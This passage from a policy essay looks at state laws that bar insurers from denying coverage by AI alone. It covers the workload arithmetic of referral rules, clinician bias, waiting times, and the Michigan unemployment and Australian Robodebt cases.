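Many insurers must already have a medical professional review every denial. Where state law also bars denial by AI alone but leaves approvals free, the result is a one-sided rule under which the system may approve a request but has to refer it to a person if it would deny it. (Some laws, such as Alabama's and Nebraska's, seem from these summaries to cover all coverage decisions, so an insurer would have to check whether the system may even approve alone.)

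In the benefits office, such a rule would lower the 7.5% threshold for denying a claim without review to zero.

The rule still allows an insurer to automate most of the work. Suppose it receives 1,000 requests. The system approves 800, and clinicians review the other 200. If the clinicians used to spend six minutes on each of the 1,000 requests, the same staff now have half an hour for each of the 200. But the insurer could instead dismiss four fifths of them and have the rest still spend six minutes on each request. Many state bills don't specify how thorough the review has to be, which PYMNTS identifies as a problem for enforcement.

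The selection also gives a clinician a higher share of requests that don't merit approval: 70 of her 200 files (35%), compared with 7% of all requests. She knows the system declined to approve all 200, so she may start to treat a referral as a recommendation to deny. If she does, some of the 130 patients who should get their treatment could be refused it. Mello and colleagues propose that insurers attest that a professional assesses complex requests without an AI-written summary or a recommended denial, even if this saves less time.

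Supporters of the rule want an independent clinical judgement before anyone loses access to care. The insurers' trade group AHIP wants one national approach instead, and insurers warn that varying state rules raise compliance costs and divert money from patient care. The one-sided rule also adds expense when an insurer automates approvals too freely, because the insurer and its customers then pay for treatment that does no good. Most requests deserve approval anyway, so the rule seems a sensible start if someone also checks a sample of the automatic approvals.

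### The people whose cases wait

Even when automatic denial is banned, a patient can wait weeks for treatment if her insurer leaves the request open or keeps asking for documents, although federal rules now require faster decisions on prior authorization. An institution can also use uncertainty as a pretext for refusing what it doesn't want to grant. A referral rule therefore needs a deadline and a default that applies if the deadline passes, as in the abstention condition for double wages.

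In Michigan, appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016). A claimants' representative told the station that people took time off work and travelled to hearings, then had their cases dismissed. Grant Bauserman, the named plaintiff in the Michigan Supreme Court case, protested a $19,910 bill on time. The hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which seized his tax refund in June 2015, before the case was resolved. In September, the agency declared its findings void, almost ten months after making them, and returned his money.

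Under Robodebt, people had to prove their income from years earlier. Someone who received a letter in 2016 about the 2010–11 financial year might need payslips from an employer that no longer existed. Some people couldn't respond at all because of disability or distress. The department had markers for vulnerable people that were supposed to exempt them or get them more help, but Community Legal Centres Australia reports that the markers often lapsed. If a system sets aside one group's cases more often than another's, people in that group also have to do more waiting and searching for records, on top of any difference in error rates.

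The institution can look for some of the missing information itself. In the batch of 6,872 reversals in Michigan, 15% happened because the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5%, the information had arrived after the original decision and was already on file. Mello and colleagues suggest using AI to check whether a request is complete before a doctor's office sends it, and to draft appeals. If AI drafting leads many more patients to appeal, insurers will need more people to read the appeals.

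Refunds can also fail to reach people. In February 2019, Michigan was still looking for about 500 residents it owed refunds, according to *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (State of Michigan, 2019).
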